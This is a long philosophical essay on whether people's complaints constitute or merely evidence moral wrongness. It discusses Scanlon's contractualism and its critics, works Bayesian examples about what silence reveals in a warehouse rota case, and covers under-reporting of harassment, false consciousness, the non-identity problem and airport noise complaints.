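A theory that ranked the two rotas only by how well off they left people could not give both answers. So on this model, complaints affect the answer in a way that people's levels of well-being alone do not. But it is hard to believe that the manager gains a stronger complaint because he could have treated A appallingly. A contractualist will probably say that the manager was never entitled to keep A on call, so that option shouldn't count. The contractualist then needs a moral belief about entitlements before working out who has the strongest complaint.

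### The circularity objection

Judging whether a rejection is reasonable may therefore already depend on moral beliefs. This objection is separate from the redundancy objection, since reasonable rejection might add something to an account of wrongness and still depend on the beliefs it is supposed to explain.

Scanlon supports his theory partly by deriving conclusions from it that we already find plausible. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, worries that these derivations might be "fudged". Scanlon has a lot of freedom to decide what is reasonable, so a derivation might seem convincing only because we already accept its conclusion. If so, the derivation would be poor evidence for the theory.

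Gibbard imagines settlers who divide up land for ranching in a way that nobody can reasonably reject. Then they discover oil, worth far more than the cattle, under some of the ranches. The owners of those ranches say that the oil comes with the land. The others say that nobody was thinking of oil when they divided the land, so everyone should share the oil. To decide who can reasonably reject which proposal, we might ask who would get less than their due, but that is the same as asking who has a right to the oil.

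Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, argues that circularity matters more if Scanlon is explaining what wrongness is than if he is offering only a criterion for telling right from wrong. A criterion can use some moral beliefs to test others, as Scanlon does when he holds other principles fixed while assessing one. Adams's example is harmless free riding, where someone breaks a rule because enough other people are keeping it. Scanlon thinks we can reasonably reject principles that allow this because they are unfair. But some unfairness is too trivial to forbid, so Scanlon must mean that free riding is unfair enough for us to require people not to do it. Adams finds that hard to distinguish from judging it wrong.

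Suikkanen replies that contractualists can start from beliefs that aren't about right and wrong, such as our views about what we have reason to avoid in our own lives, and use these to test our moral views. If someone rejects a principle because it permits cruelty, for instance, only the severe physical or psychological damage counts as her reason. We add the condemnation in the word "cruel" later, when we find that nobody has a strong enough opposing reason.

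He also thinks we can criticise these starting points. Some rest on factual mistakes. People may reject a demanding duty to help others because they think it would take over their lives, forgetting that taxes and fire brigades can provide much of that help. Other starting points are inconsistent. Having fun is a reason to throw a party, but it may stop being one if there has just been an accident nearby. If I dismiss your reason on grounds like these, I must dismiss mine when the same grounds apply. Hieronymi adds that thinking about what people could reject can change our minds about hard questions such as assisted suicide, which would be surprising if such thinking only repeated what we already believed.

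These replies work fairly well for the warehouse case. A worker can have a reason to want her child collected from school without having any opinion about the ethics of rotas. The replies help much less with the oil case. The settlers can agree on all the facts, and each side can be consistent. They disagree about who is entitled to the oil, so reasonable rejection can't settle the question unless it draws on something else, such as the effects of having one general rule about property rather than another.

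Another of Gibbard's examples casts doubt on the restriction to personal reasons. Someone might reject every principle that permits bear-baiting, for the sake of the bears. Scanlon excludes this reason because she isn't objecting on her own behalf. But Gibbard can't see how the exclusion follows from the idea of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The exclusion seems to rest on an earlier decision about what we owe to each other, and Ridge's answer to the redundancy objection depends on that exclusion.

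In his 1998 book, Scanlon accepted that the idea of reasonableness has moral content. In *Morality and Responsibility*, Scanlon (2025) says he is "continuing to struggle with" the problem of how much moral content there is in facts about whether people have sufficient reason to reject a principle.

### Wrongness as a further reason

Hieronymi thinks the redundancy objection overlooks what is most attractive about Scanlon's theory. It would be wrong to stamp on her foot for fun, and her pain is clearly part of the explanation. But her dentist also causes her pain and does nothing wrong. A utilitarian would explain the difference by the good effects of dentistry. Scanlon would say that she could reasonably reject any principle that permits the stamping. So someone who stamps on her foot ignores her interests and also denies her standing to help determine the terms on which they live together.

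Scanlon calls an act's wrongness a higher-order reason against the act, because it depends on other reasons, such as pain, but adds something to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this higher-order fact also unifies morality. Murder and plagiarism harm people in very different ways, but we can't justify either to others.

Hieronymi compares this with etiquette. Thanking your host and replying promptly to invitations serve different purposes, but failing to do either upsets people's conventional expectations. If a particular failure also shows ingratitude, the upset expectations may be the least important thing about it. Similarly, Scanlon needn't say that being unjustifiable is the most important reason not to torture a baby. Hieronymi says that someone who refrained mainly because torture was wrong in Scanlon's sense, and not because of the suffering, would be "monstrous".

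The unifying role is some evidence for the constitutive view but doesn't prove it, because even a perfect match between wrongness and unjustifiability wouldn't show which explains the other. A critic can also accept that torturers deny their victims' standing, but hold that the agony already explains why torture is wrong and that denying standing is a further bad thing torturers do. Hieronymi thinks that someone who still agrees with Thomson simply has a different view of why morality matters.

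Suikkanen describes an argument of Ridge's that tries to go further. The victim's agony gives her a reason to object, but the torturer doesn't feel it, so we need to explain why it gives *him* a reason to stop. Contractualists answer that he has reason to be able to justify what he does to her. A critic will say that everybody has a reason to reduce suffering, whoever feels it. Suikkanen answers that this reason seems too weak, since it is perfectly rational to see a film instead of giving the money to a charity that prevents torture. But perhaps we have a much stronger reason not to torture people ourselves than to stop others from doing it, and one could hold that without appealing to reasonable rejection.

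### Scanlon's revisions of 2004 and 2007

In 1998, Scanlon claimed to be describing the property of wrongness itself. Parfit objects that if "wrong" just means "forbidden by a principle that nobody could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula is only the claim that acts forbidden by such principles are forbidden by such principles, which everyone, including Thomson, could accept. Parfit thinks Scanlon should claim instead that being forbidden in this way *makes* acts wrong in other senses, such as being blameworthy or giving the agent reason for remorse.

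Scanlon largely conceded the point in 2004, writing in a passage Parfit quotes that he "should have avoided describing contractualism as an account of the property of moral ...". He thought he could drop this claim without changing the rest of his theory. In the revised version, the harm an act does may make it reasonable to reject any principle that permits the act, which makes the act wrong in the contractualist sense. Being wrong in that sense then makes it wrong in the general sense.

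Scanlon returned to the subject in *Wrongness and Reasons* (2007), partly to answer Parfit's suggestion that his theory is true only of whatever part of morality happens to fit it. He applies a "remorse test", comparing the reasons we have to care about having committed different kinds of moral fault. He finds that our reasons to care about wronging other people differ from our reasons to care about, for example, wasting our talents, and concludes that what we owe to each other is a subject of its own. According to Suikkanen's *Contractualism* (2020), Scanlon now presents his theory as a view about which standards we should use to judge actions and what reasons support those standards.

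The 2004 revision gives up the idea that wrongness and reasonable rejection are the same fact, so McNaughton and Rawling's argument against that idea no longer applies. But the revision makes Thomson's question harder to avoid. If wrongness in the general sense is a further fact, why doesn't the harm produce it directly?

In *Contractualism as Meta-Ethics*, Cullity and Southwood (2025) distinguish four things that an "account of wrongness" might mean now that Scanlon has dropped the original claim. They find problems with three and develop the fourth, but they say that even the fourth doesn't vindicate his thesis that acts are wrong *because* principles that nobody could reasonably reject rule them out. Scanlon has not retreated to the evidential view. He still describes his theory as reductive, since it explains right and wrong by whether people have sufficient reasons to reject principles.

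### What would make the constitutive view collapse

The constitutive view would reduce to the evidential view if something else both made acts wrong and determined which rejections were reasonable. Suppose that A could reasonably reject the one-day rule only when it lowered the total well-being of everyone affected, and that the rule was wrong because it lowered total well-being. Her grounds for rejection would then be a by-product, like the rash. The same would be true if her rejection was reasonable only because the rule was already wrong.

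A critic has to show that we can explain why A's burden matters as much as it does without mentioning what A could refuse to accept. Finding another theory that condemns the same acts isn't enough, because that would leave open which theory explains the wrongness. Her best candidate for such an explanation is probably a principle that we may not impose a heavy burden on one person to spare many others a slight inconvenience. This would protect A and Jones without any reference to complaints.

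A contractualist will ask why we should accept that principle. Her own answer will be that we owe a justification to each person separately, and nobody suffers the sum of the inconveniences. The critic can say that the principle is basic and needs no explanation. Scanlon's theory then has the advantage of explaining something the critic has to assume. The advantage is smaller in cases like the oil, where Scanlon has to assume something too. So reasonable rejection plausibly explains part of why some acts are wrong, but nobody has shown that it explains all wrongs of the kind Scanlon has in mind.

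If the critics were right, reasonable complaints would also be a strange kind of evidence. To find out whether A could reasonably reject the one-day rule, the manager has to examine her burdens and everyone else's, and on the critics' view he would then already know enough to judge the rule. Asking what A could reject might still help him notice something he had missed, whereas he can learn from a petition about burdens he has never heard of.

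## What follows when nobody complains

Suppose the one-day rule has been in force for a year and nobody in the warehouse has complained. The rule may suit everyone, or the workers may hate it but fear losing hours if they say so. They may be worn out and blame themselves for planning badly, because it has never occurred to them that a rota could work differently. They may have given up their evening classes so long ago that they no longer want them. Some of those who bear the burden can't complain, such as a worker's baby who spends every night with a different neighbour.

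The manager hears no complaints in any of these cases. If he treats complaints as evidence of a wrong, he needs to find out why nobody is complaining. If he thinks only actual complaints can make a rule wrong, he has nothing more to find out. If he is a contractualist, he still has to find out what complaints the workers would have reason to make.

### How much the manager can learn from silence

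The manager originally thought it 0.2 probable that the rule was wrong. He expected workers to complain with probability 0.6 about a wrong rule and 0.1 about an acceptable one, so he expected silence with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9. By Bayes' rule, hearing nothing should lower his probability to

0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.10.

Out of 100 such warehouses, 80 are silent, and the rule is wrong in 8 of them.

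Now suppose that fear cuts all complaining to a fifth. Workers then complain with probability 0.12 about a wrong rule and 0.02 about an acceptable one, and silence lowers the manager's probability only to

0.88 × 0.2 ÷ (0.88 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8) = 0.176 ÷ 0.960 ≈ 0.18.

A complaint is still equally strong evidence of a wrong, because the likelihood ratio is still 6. Fear is therefore a reason to discount the workers' silence but not their complaints.

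Workers could also be more afraid to complain about wrong rules than about acceptable ones, since a manager who imposes bad rules may also punish people for objecting to them. If workers complained about wrong rules with probability 0.05 and about acceptable rules with probability 0.1, silence would be slightly more likely under a wrong rule, and it should make an outside inspector a little *more* suspicious.

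| Assumption about the staff | Silence if the rule is wrong | Silence if it is acceptable | Probability that the rule is wrong, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| They complain freely | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Fear cuts all complaints to a fifth | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Fear mainly stops complaints about wrong rules | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| They are unable to complain | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

The manager may not know how frightened his staff are. If he thinks it equally likely that they complain freely and that fear has cut their complaints to a fifth, silence should lower his probability that the rule is wrong to about 0.15. It should also raise his probability that they are afraid from 0.5 to about 0.55, since frightened people are quieter. He would learn less from a second silent year than from the first, because whatever kept people quiet last year is probably still doing so.

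### Measuring the complaints people don't make

To apply these formulas to a real case, we need to know how often people complain when something is wrong. This is difficult because nobody records the problems that people don't mention. If a city receives few reports of fallen branches from one district, the district may have few fallen branches, or its residents may rarely report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports of the same incident to distinguish these two possibilities.

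The first report of a fallen branch shows that the branch is there, and the rate of further reports then shows how readily people report such things. Liu and colleagues estimate this rate by dividing the number of further reports by the time in which they could have arrived, which ends when the city inspects the problem or after a fixed period. If ten branches attract 20 further reports over a combined 100 days, for example, the rate is 0.2 reports a day for each branch. Assuming that reports arrive independently and at a constant average rate, the first report takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 days to arrive. This delay can be estimated even though nobody recorded when the branches fell.

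Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made between 2017 and 2020. They estimated that people took 2.2 days on average to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Problems with roots, sewers and pavements took much longer to report, an estimated 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Reporting was faster in densely populated areas and in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents, though each of these associations was modest. In Chicago, people also reported urgent problems sooner and some neighbourhoods reported much faster than others, but some of the demographic patterns differed.

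In New York, counting reports would not have identified the neighbourhoods that were slow to report problems, because those that reported fastest had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree. Slow reporting also delayed repairs, since the city acts on reports. For the most dangerous problems, the median time from occurrence to repair was within 2 days in Manhattan and about 14 in Queens, partly because the city also took longer to respond in Queens. The parks department was considering sending inspectors to areas where people report less, without waiting for reports.

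The method suits problems that several strangers can come across separately. It would work for a broken light in the warehouse yard, but not for a supervisor who insults one worker in private. It also can't reveal an incident that nobody reports.

Researchers usually study private wrongs by surveying people about what happened to them and what they did about it. Feldblum and Lipnic (2016), in *Report of the Co-Chairs of the EEOC Select Task Force*, reviewed such studies of workplace harassment for the agency that enforces US law against discrimination at work. In two of the studies, only about 30% of people who experienced harassment spoke to a supervisor, manager or union representative. Most estimates of the share who filed a formal complaint were between 6% and 13%. Many more complained to friends, who could do little about it.

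Even if 13% of harassed workers complain, the upper figure, silence is weak evidence that no harassment is happening. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is harassing a particular worker, and the worker files no complaint. If nobody ever complained without cause, this silence would lower the manager's estimate to about 18%. If people sometimes complained without cause, the estimate would fall even less.

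More serious harassment is reported more often, but it still usually goes unreported. In one study, women formally reported unwanted touching 8% of the time and sexual coercion 30% of the time. People who kept quiet feared that others would disbelieve them, blame them, do nothing, or retaliate. Feldblum and Lipnic think these fears are well founded, and cite a 2003 study in which 75% of employees who spoke out against workplace mistreatment faced some form of retaliation. The psychologist Mindy Bergman told the task force that reporting harassment was often unreasonable for employees, because reporting did harm about as often as it helped.

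A harassed worker can have a reasonable complaint and also sufficient reason not to tell anyone. Contractualists can agree that her silence is reasonable without concluding that she accepts the treatment.

Almost all of these figures concern harassment based on sex, many come from studies in the 1980s and 1990s, and the results varied with the workplace. How researchers choose respondents and word their questions also heavily affects estimates of how common harassment is.

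### Burdens that people don't recognise or no longer mind

A survey can find a frightened worker, but it may miss one who thinks her exhaustion is her own fault. The philosopher Sally Haslanger uses the word "ideology" for shared social meanings that sustain an injustice by hiding or distorting it. In *Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (2020), she argues that people who have grown up with an unjust practice may not experience it as unjust, or even recognize it as a practice that could be different. Others may feel vaguely dissatisfied, and some may see exactly what is wrong but comply because everyone else does and they have no better option.

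If she is right, including the workers in a meeting may not be enough. They know how the rota works, but they may not know what is wrong with it. Haslanger describes how people in this position can reach a complaint through what feminists call consciousness raising. It often begins with a "gut refusal" to go along with something. This isn't yet a complaint, since a child who doesn't want to go to bed may have the same feeling without giving her parents any reason to change her bedtime. So the person talks to others in her position, away from people who would correct her, and asks whether the same thing happens to them. Together they look for a cause, check their explanation against other evidence, and only then claim that the practice is unjust.

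Sometimes people also need a new word before they can complain. In 1974, a group of Black women who became known as the Combahee River Collective began meeting and comparing their experiences. They found that other people had thought all of them ugly because they were smart, and they called this "smart-ugly". Each woman could have mistaken this judgment for a fact about herself until she heard that the others had faced it too.

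One could say that such a group discovers a complaint its members already had, or that it creates a new one. If actual complaints make things wrong, a warehouse rule that was acceptable on Monday could become wrong on Tuesday because the workers had talked to each other. Haslanger takes no position on what moral facts ultimately are, and she thinks new concepts can change social life as well as describe it. But she insists that a group's new outlook can be mistaken, however powerful it feels, and that the group should test it. That advice makes most sense if the complaint is about something that existed before the meeting.

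The workers who have given up evening classes are a harder case, because they may not feel even a vague dissatisfaction. Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to what they can get. The silence of people with such preferences can accurately reflect how they feel. If the workers no longer mind losing their evenings, they suffer less, and a utilitarian who counts only suffering has less reason to change the rule.

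The Complaint Model has the same weakness if we measure well-being by how satisfied people are. In the earlier example, worker A was at level 20 with short notice and 60 with long notice. Suppose she gets used to short notice and her level with short notice rises to 50. Her complaint against short notice falls from 3.27 to √60 − √50 ≈ 0.67, while the manager's complaint against long notice stays at 1.12. The model now favours short notice, even though A is no more able to see a doctor than before. To avoid this, we would have to measure her level by something other than satisfaction, such as what she is able to do.

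Scanlon can avoid it too, because he asks what anyone in A's position would have reason to want. But then somebody has to tell A that she has reason to want free evenings when she says she doesn't. She might be right, because people who learned a preference under pressure might have formed it anyway. The manager could get some evidence by trying a fixed rota for three months and then asking A whether she wants to go back. If she doesn't, her earlier contentment probably reflected what was on offer more than what she valued, although she may just have adapted again.

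### False consciousness and Lane's dilemma

Silence is an especially awkward problem for Kitcher's method of moral inquiry, which starts with somebody's resentment. He calls one form of this silence "false consciousness". A community treats certain ways of life as proper for one group but not another, although some members of the excluded group could do well at them, and at least some members accept the restriction. In the extreme case everybody accepts it, so nobody complains. Kitcher's main example is the restriction of women to certain roles. If women don't protest, even sympathetic men who would gladly listen may infer that nothing is wrong.

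This is why Kitcher wants periodic reviews of such restrictions. According to Kellogg's list of his principles, people should decide how urgent a review is by estimating how much suffering and confinement the restriction would cause if the assumptions behind it were unwarranted. Under another principle, if people argue that they needn't sympathise with a group's complaint because of what is supposedly proper for that group, they should open a second inquiry into whether it really is proper.

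Benedict Lane, in *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, asks what could justify the review if the right procedure is all there is to moral progress. He sets aside cases where some women object and men ignore them, since Kitcher's rules already condemn leaving people out of the conversation. He accepts that the rules can correct many factual mistakes. Ideal participants would know, for instance, that women's lack of education doesn't prove they can't learn if nobody has let them study. But the rules apply only once a conversation has begun, and in the extreme case nobody has a reason to begin one.

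Kitcher could say that women's acceptance of their roles is suspect because they learned it by deferring to men. Lane replies that a belief with a bad origin may still be justified. One might answer that beliefs formed this way are unlikely to be morally true, but a pure proceduralist doesn't think there is any moral truth apart from the procedure. One might also say that an ideal conversation would condemn how women came to accept their roles, but it might do so and still endorse the roles. Kitcher also can't object that false consciousness will lead later conversations to the wrong conclusions, because on a purely procedural view no conclusion is correct independently of the procedure.

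So Lane presents a dilemma. Kitcher can accept that people have no duty to make moral progress when nobody complains, and that it makes no sense to speak of progress in that situation. Or he can say that the restrictions were bad before anyone resented them, but then he relies on a standard outside the procedure, so the procedure is no longer pure.

Lane thinks there are good reasons to accept the first option. People nearly always need somebody to tell them that something is morally amiss. He considers it silly to start an inquiry every so often just to be safe. He also suspects that we can diagnose extreme false consciousness only in hindsight, when our own moral outlook has changed.

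These reasons are mostly about what people can know. If nobody could have told the manager that the rule was wrong, perhaps we shouldn't blame him for keeping it, but it doesn't follow that the rule was acceptable. Lane writes that without perceived problems there is nothing wrong, "or at least, nothing blameworthy", in failing to make progress, and the dispute is about the difference between those two claims. Periodic checks can be sensible even when nobody has complained, as New York's plan to inspect unreported trees shows. A tree inspector knows what a rotten tree looks like, while moral reviewers may not know what to look for, which makes their task difficult but not pointless.

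The second option therefore seems better, even though it means giving up a pure procedure. Kitcher might soften it by letting an inquiry begin with a complaint that well-informed people *would* make. He already relies on what an ideal conversation would conclude, so this would be a small change to his method. But a restriction could then be a problem even if nobody resented it, and his view would be much closer to Scanlon's.

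### Working out the objections nobody has made

For Scanlon, a worker who stays silent because she is afraid or blames herself can have the same reason to reject the principle behind the one-day rule as a worker who signs a petition, so her silence doesn't make the rule acceptable. But without a petition, someone else has to work out what her reason is and how strong it is. The manager could look at absence records, run an anonymous survey, or talk to former employees, who no longer risk their jobs by complaining. He shouldn't rely on his own imagination, because he has an interest in believing that the burden is light.

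He can at least hope that the workers will correct him one day, which an infant or an animal can't do. Beings who can't complain are silent whether or not anything is wrong, so in the calculation their silence leaves the probability at 0.2, and we have to look for other evidence. A baby's crying and a dog's yelping are good evidence of distress, but not of whether anyone has acted wrongly, since a baby also cries when a doctor vaccinates her. James's theory can include infants and animals, because he holds that any creature's desire creates some obligation, whether or not the creature can speak.

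Babies are harder for contractualists to account for, because a baby can't consider a principle, let alone reject one. One answer is to imagine a trustee who asks which principles there is reason to reject on the baby's behalf. Another is that most babies grow up and can then ask their parents to justify how they were treated. The second answer doesn't cover the babies in Thomson's torture example, who never grow up but whose suffering Scanlon still counts as grounds for rejection. So it seems to be enough that the victim has interests on which someone could base an objection, even if the victim will never be able to object.

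But a bear has such interests too, and Scanlon leaves animals out of his theory. On his view, the bear's pain counts directly against baiting it, while a baby's pain makes torture wrong by giving grounds for rejecting a principle. A critic will find it more natural to explain both cases the same way. Contractualists can reply that we owe babies a justification that we don't owe bears, so torturing a baby is wrong in an additional way. Or they can let trustees speak for bears too, but then it would be harder to explain wrongness by a relationship between people who can justify themselves to each other.

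### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't complain now, but many of them will be able to later. If a firm buries waste that will poison a town in two hundred years, the townspeople will then have an obvious complaint, and it would be absurd for the firm to treat their silence now as a sign that it has done nothing wrong. Some choices also affect which people will exist, which raises a further difficulty that philosophers call the non-identity problem.

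In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz discusses a case from the philosopher David Boonin. Wilma wants a baby. Her doctor tells her that a medical condition makes any child she conceives now more likely to be incurably blind, but that the risk will fall to the average if she first takes a cheap pill every day for two months. She finds this inconvenient and conceives at once. Her daughter, Pebbles, is blind. Pebbles faces real hardships and wishes she could see, but she is glad to be alive. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different child, a sighted boy called Rocks.

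It seems that Wilma should have waited, but it is hard to say who can complain. If Wilma had waited, Pebbles would not have been better off, because she would never have existed. Rocks does not exist. Wilma is the only one who would have lost anything by waiting. Asking Pebbles wouldn't settle whether Wilma acted wrongly, since Pebbles could be just as glad to be alive either way.

Katz explains why many philosophers are dissatisfied with the view that Wilma acted wrongly because she made the world contain less well-being than it might have. If Wilma only failed to improve the world, Pebbles has no special standing to resent her, just as passers-by lack the standing of someone hit by a careless driver. Courts would face a similar problem if a child sued a doctor for negligence without which the child would not have existed.

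Scanlon's generic reasons offer another way to condemn what Wilma did. We ask what anyone in the position of a parent or a future child would have reason to reject, rather than what Pebbles or Rocks could reject. To illustrate this with the Complaint Model and invented numbers, suppose that Wilma's child would be at level 50 if she conceives now and 70 if she waits, while Wilma would be at 80 or 79. Pebbles herself has no complaint, because 50 is the only level she could have had. But the position of Wilma's child could be filled at either 50 or 70, so the complaint from that position against conceiving now is √70 − √50 ≈ 1.30. Wilma's complaint against waiting is √80 − √79 ≈ 0.06. A principle that lets parents skip the pills therefore fails the test.

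Katz agrees that contractualists can reach this conclusion, but he distinguishes acting wrongly from wronging somebody. In his example, Abraham drives home drunk and narrowly regains control as he passes Bill, who is unhurt. Abraham has acted wrongly and has wronged Bill by putting him at risk. If the road had been empty, Abraham would still have acted wrongly but wouldn't have wronged anyone in particular. Katz thinks Wilma's case may be like the empty road, because Pebbles didn't exist to be put at risk when Wilma ignored her doctor.

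He also considers how Wilma could justify her decision to Pebbles now. She could point out that Pebbles owes her existence to it. Pebbles might count her life as a benefit that outweighs the hardships. Or, as the philosopher R. Jay Wallace suggests, her attachment to her life and her mother might give her reason to affirm the decision on which they depended. In either case, Katz thinks, Pebbles could reasonably accept Wilma's justification, so Wilma hasn't wronged her.

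Other contractualists, including Rahul Kumar, think that Wilma does wrong Pebbles. Wilma owed a certain level of care to her future child, and that child turned out to be Pebbles. On their view, one person can wrong another without making her worse off, as Abraham wronged Bill. They can also deny that being glad of the result removes the complaint. If the manager assigns a worker to nights because of her race and she meets her husband on the night shift, she may be very glad of the assignment and still have a complaint against the manager. Katz could answer that the worker already existed when the manager wronged her, so her case shows only that gladness doesn't cancel an existing complaint, not how Pebbles came to have one.

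Katz thinks the case exposes a tension in Scanlon's theory, which might be about which acts are wrong or about what it is to wrong someone. If it is about which acts are wrong, Scanlon can condemn Wilma's decision by considering the position of her future child. But the complaint that makes the decision wrong would belong to that position, and the only person who ever occupies it may have no complaint of her own. If the theory is about wronging people, every wrong has a victim who can object to it, but Scanlon may be unable to say that Wilma did anything wrong.

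## What follows when a complaint is mistaken

Workers can complain about something that isn't wrong, for example because the burden they object to doesn't exist. Suppose ten of them misread a new rota, think it puts them on nights, and demand that the manager withdraw it.

In a second warehouse, which supplies hospitals, short notice is the only way to send out urgent medicines in time. The workers there lose their free evenings, and they say that the one-day rule is wrong. In this example, the rule isn't wrong, because every alternative would burden patients far more. The workers are therefore mistaken about the rule, although the burden they complain of is real.

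People can also be right that something is wrong but mistaken about what the wrong is. In a third warehouse, the workers accuse the manager of deciding the shifts days ahead and hiding them out of spite. In fact he decides them minutes before he posts them. But most of his orders arrive a week early, so he could easily give a week's notice. Neither he nor the workers have realized this.

| Mistake | Actual complaints as evidence | Actual complaints as constitutive (James) | Reasonable complaints as constitutive |
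|---|---|---|---|
| The burden doesn't exist (misread rota) | A false positive | A genuine demand, which other demands may outweigh | Nobody has the reason that the workers think they have |
| The burden is real but justified (hospital supplies) | A false positive about the rule, but accurate about the burden | A genuine demand, which other demands outweigh | The workers have a reason to object, but not a sufficient one |
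| The wrong is real but misdescribed (spite) | Correct about the rule, but not about the manager's motives | A genuine demand for earlier notice | The workers have a reasonable complaint, but not the one they made |

A manager who treats complaints as evidence can easily mishandle the accusation of spite. He may check only whether he hid the rota, find that he didn't, and dismiss the complaint without asking why people were so unhappy about the notice.

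### When to act on a complaint that may be mistaken

A manager who acts on complaints will sometimes change a rule that was acceptable. In the earlier example of 100 warehouses, workers complained in 20, and the rule was acceptable in 8 of those. We can work out how sure he needs to be that a rule is unacceptable before he changes it.

Let p be the probability that the rule is wrong, now that he has heard the complaint. Let N be the cost of a needless change and L the cost of leaving a wrong in place. If he changes the rule, he makes a mistake only if it was acceptable, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × N. If he keeps it, he makes a mistake only if it was wrong, so the expected cost is p × L. Changing the rule is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × N, which is the same as

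p > N ÷ (N + L).

Suppose that leaving a wrong in place is twice as bad as a needless change, so that N is 1 and L is 2. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or one third. The petition raised the manager's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, so he should change the rule. The expected loss is 0.4 if he changes it and 1.2 if he keeps it. A much weaker complaint would have been enough, since any likelihood ratio above 2 would raise his probability from 0.2 to more than one third. But if he believed his workers grumbled about everything, the petition would raise his probability only to 0.23, and he would keep the rule.

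If managers at all 100 warehouses changed the rule when workers complained, there would be 8 needless changes, and 8 wrong rules would stay in place because nobody had complained about them. Counting a loss of 1 for each needless change and 2 for each wrong rule left in place, the total loss would be 8 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 24. Ignoring all complaints would leave 20 wrong rules in place, for a loss of 40. Changing every rule would mean 80 needless changes, for a loss of 80. Acting on complaints is therefore the best of the three policies, even though two in five of the resulting changes are needless.

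The manager may not have to decide immediately. If he could find out for certain whether the rule was wrong, he would avoid the expected loss of 0.4 from changing it on the petition alone. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.4 to him, or somewhat less if the workers would suffer in the meantime. When ten people may have misread a rota, checking takes almost no effort.

A contractualist can use the same threshold, because he may be just as unsure whether anyone could reasonably reject the rule. But he will weigh the possible mistakes differently. If the rule wrongs one worker by burdening her heavily, he won't think that mistake is any less serious because the rule saves many customers a little trouble.

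### Demands that can't be mistaken

James thinks that every demand creates some obligation, so he can't say that the ten workers who misread the rota have no claim to its withdrawal. He can only say that other people's demands may outweigh theirs. But it would be strange for the manager to reply that most of their colleagues like the new rota, when he should be showing them that their names are on the day shift.

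James's theory leaves no room for mistaken complaints, which is a weakness because people ordinarily think they can be wrong to complain. When the ten workers see their names, they will probably withdraw the demand, and some may apologise, which they would have no reason to do if they had merely lost a vote. The workers in the hospital warehouse may also stop thinking that the rule wrongs them once they learn about the patients. James would have to say that these workers were never mistaken and that the patients simply wanted something more strongly.

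James could reply that people's demands depend on what else they want. He thinks even someone alone in the universe has to make his ideals consistent, because some of them will "return to haunt him with more obstinate regrets" if he violates them. The ten workers want the manager to withdraw the rota only because they want to sleep at night, which the rota already lets them do. So their demand fails by their own standards, and James can say this without appealing to a moral order above them.

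This is probably his best answer, but it would require him to ignore a demand that people are actually making on the grounds that they wouldn't make it if they knew the facts. Only informed demands would then create obligations, which would bring his view closer to the view that reasonable complaints constitute wrongness. The answer also doesn't help with a mugger who demands your phone without being mistaken about the facts.

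James could also appeal to experiment. If the manager withdrew the rota and the workers were no happier, he would learn that their demand had been misguided. But if somebody had misread the rota, it would be easier to find the mistake by checking it.

Kitcher has less trouble with factual mistakes, because the well-informed participants in his ideal conversation wouldn't endorse a complaint about night shifts that nobody has to work.

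James's view handles the accusation of spite better. The workers want earlier notice, and on his view this gives the manager some obligation to provide it, even though they are wrong about the manager's motives. James also hopes that the winning side in any conflict will partly serve the losers' interests. The hospital warehouse might, for example, keep its one-day rule but pay workers extra for the evenings it disrupts.

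### 6,852 complaints from one house

Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints in 2015. Dourado and Russell (2016), in *Airport Noise NIMBYism*, report that 6,852 of these, or 78%, came from two people in one house in the affluent Foxhall neighbourhood of Washington. Together, the two residents complained almost 19 times a day. In the same year, one person living 30 miles from Denver's airport made 73% of the complaints about it.

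Dourado and Russell wrote for the Mercatus Center, which promotes market-oriented ideas. They worry that a few persistent callers are pushing regulators towards noise standards that waste fuel and raise fares, though they admit that their figures can't show what the right standard would be. More recent national figures are also lopsided. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns* shows that the regulator received 23,251 complaints and inquiries from 5,686 people in 2024. Repeat submissions from 117 people made up 66% of the total.

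If complaints are evidence, most of the Foxhall calls add very little evidence. A household that has complained every day for months will almost certainly complain tomorrow, whether or not the flights are acceptable, so tomorrow's call has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Counting households therefore makes more sense than counting calls, and this affects comparisons between airports. In 2015, Phoenix had about 5 times as many complaints as Denver (24,247 against 4,870), but about 32 times as many households that complained (1,338 against 42).

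However, a repeated call can add some information, because it may be about a different plane. The airport had about 550 takeoffs a day in 2017, according to *Citizens Association of Georgetown v. Federal Aviation Administration* (Tatel, 2018), a federal appeals court opinion on its new departure routes. If traffic was similar in 2015 and each call was about a different takeoff, the household complained about roughly one takeoff in thirty.

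A small number of callers also doesn't show that the noise bothers only a few people. The Georgetown Dish's *Rise in Aircraft Noise Sparks Appeal* reports that Foxhall's citizens association was among the groups that brought the court case. AAAE (2023), a trade body for airports, says that a national survey found substantially more people highly annoyed by aircraft noise than a survey about thirty years earlier did.

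According to *Perception vs. Reality* (2021), Gillen and Levesque found in 1994 that noise makes complaints more likely, but that complaints also depend on several economic and social factors. The Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority's *Reagan National Community Outreach* attributes a rise in complaints partly to more concentrated flight paths and early and late flights, and partly to greater awareness among residents and the media. Concentrated flight paths expose the people beneath them to more noise, while greater awareness may just make people more likely to report noise that was already there.

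A contractualist would ask how much the noise burdens someone who lives in the Foxhall house, and whether anybody would bear a greater burden if the planes flew elsewhere. He wouldn't care whether the household called once or 6,852 times. Nor would he care that only one household called, so he couldn't dismiss its objection just because it comes from a tiny minority, as Dourado and Russell seem inclined to do.

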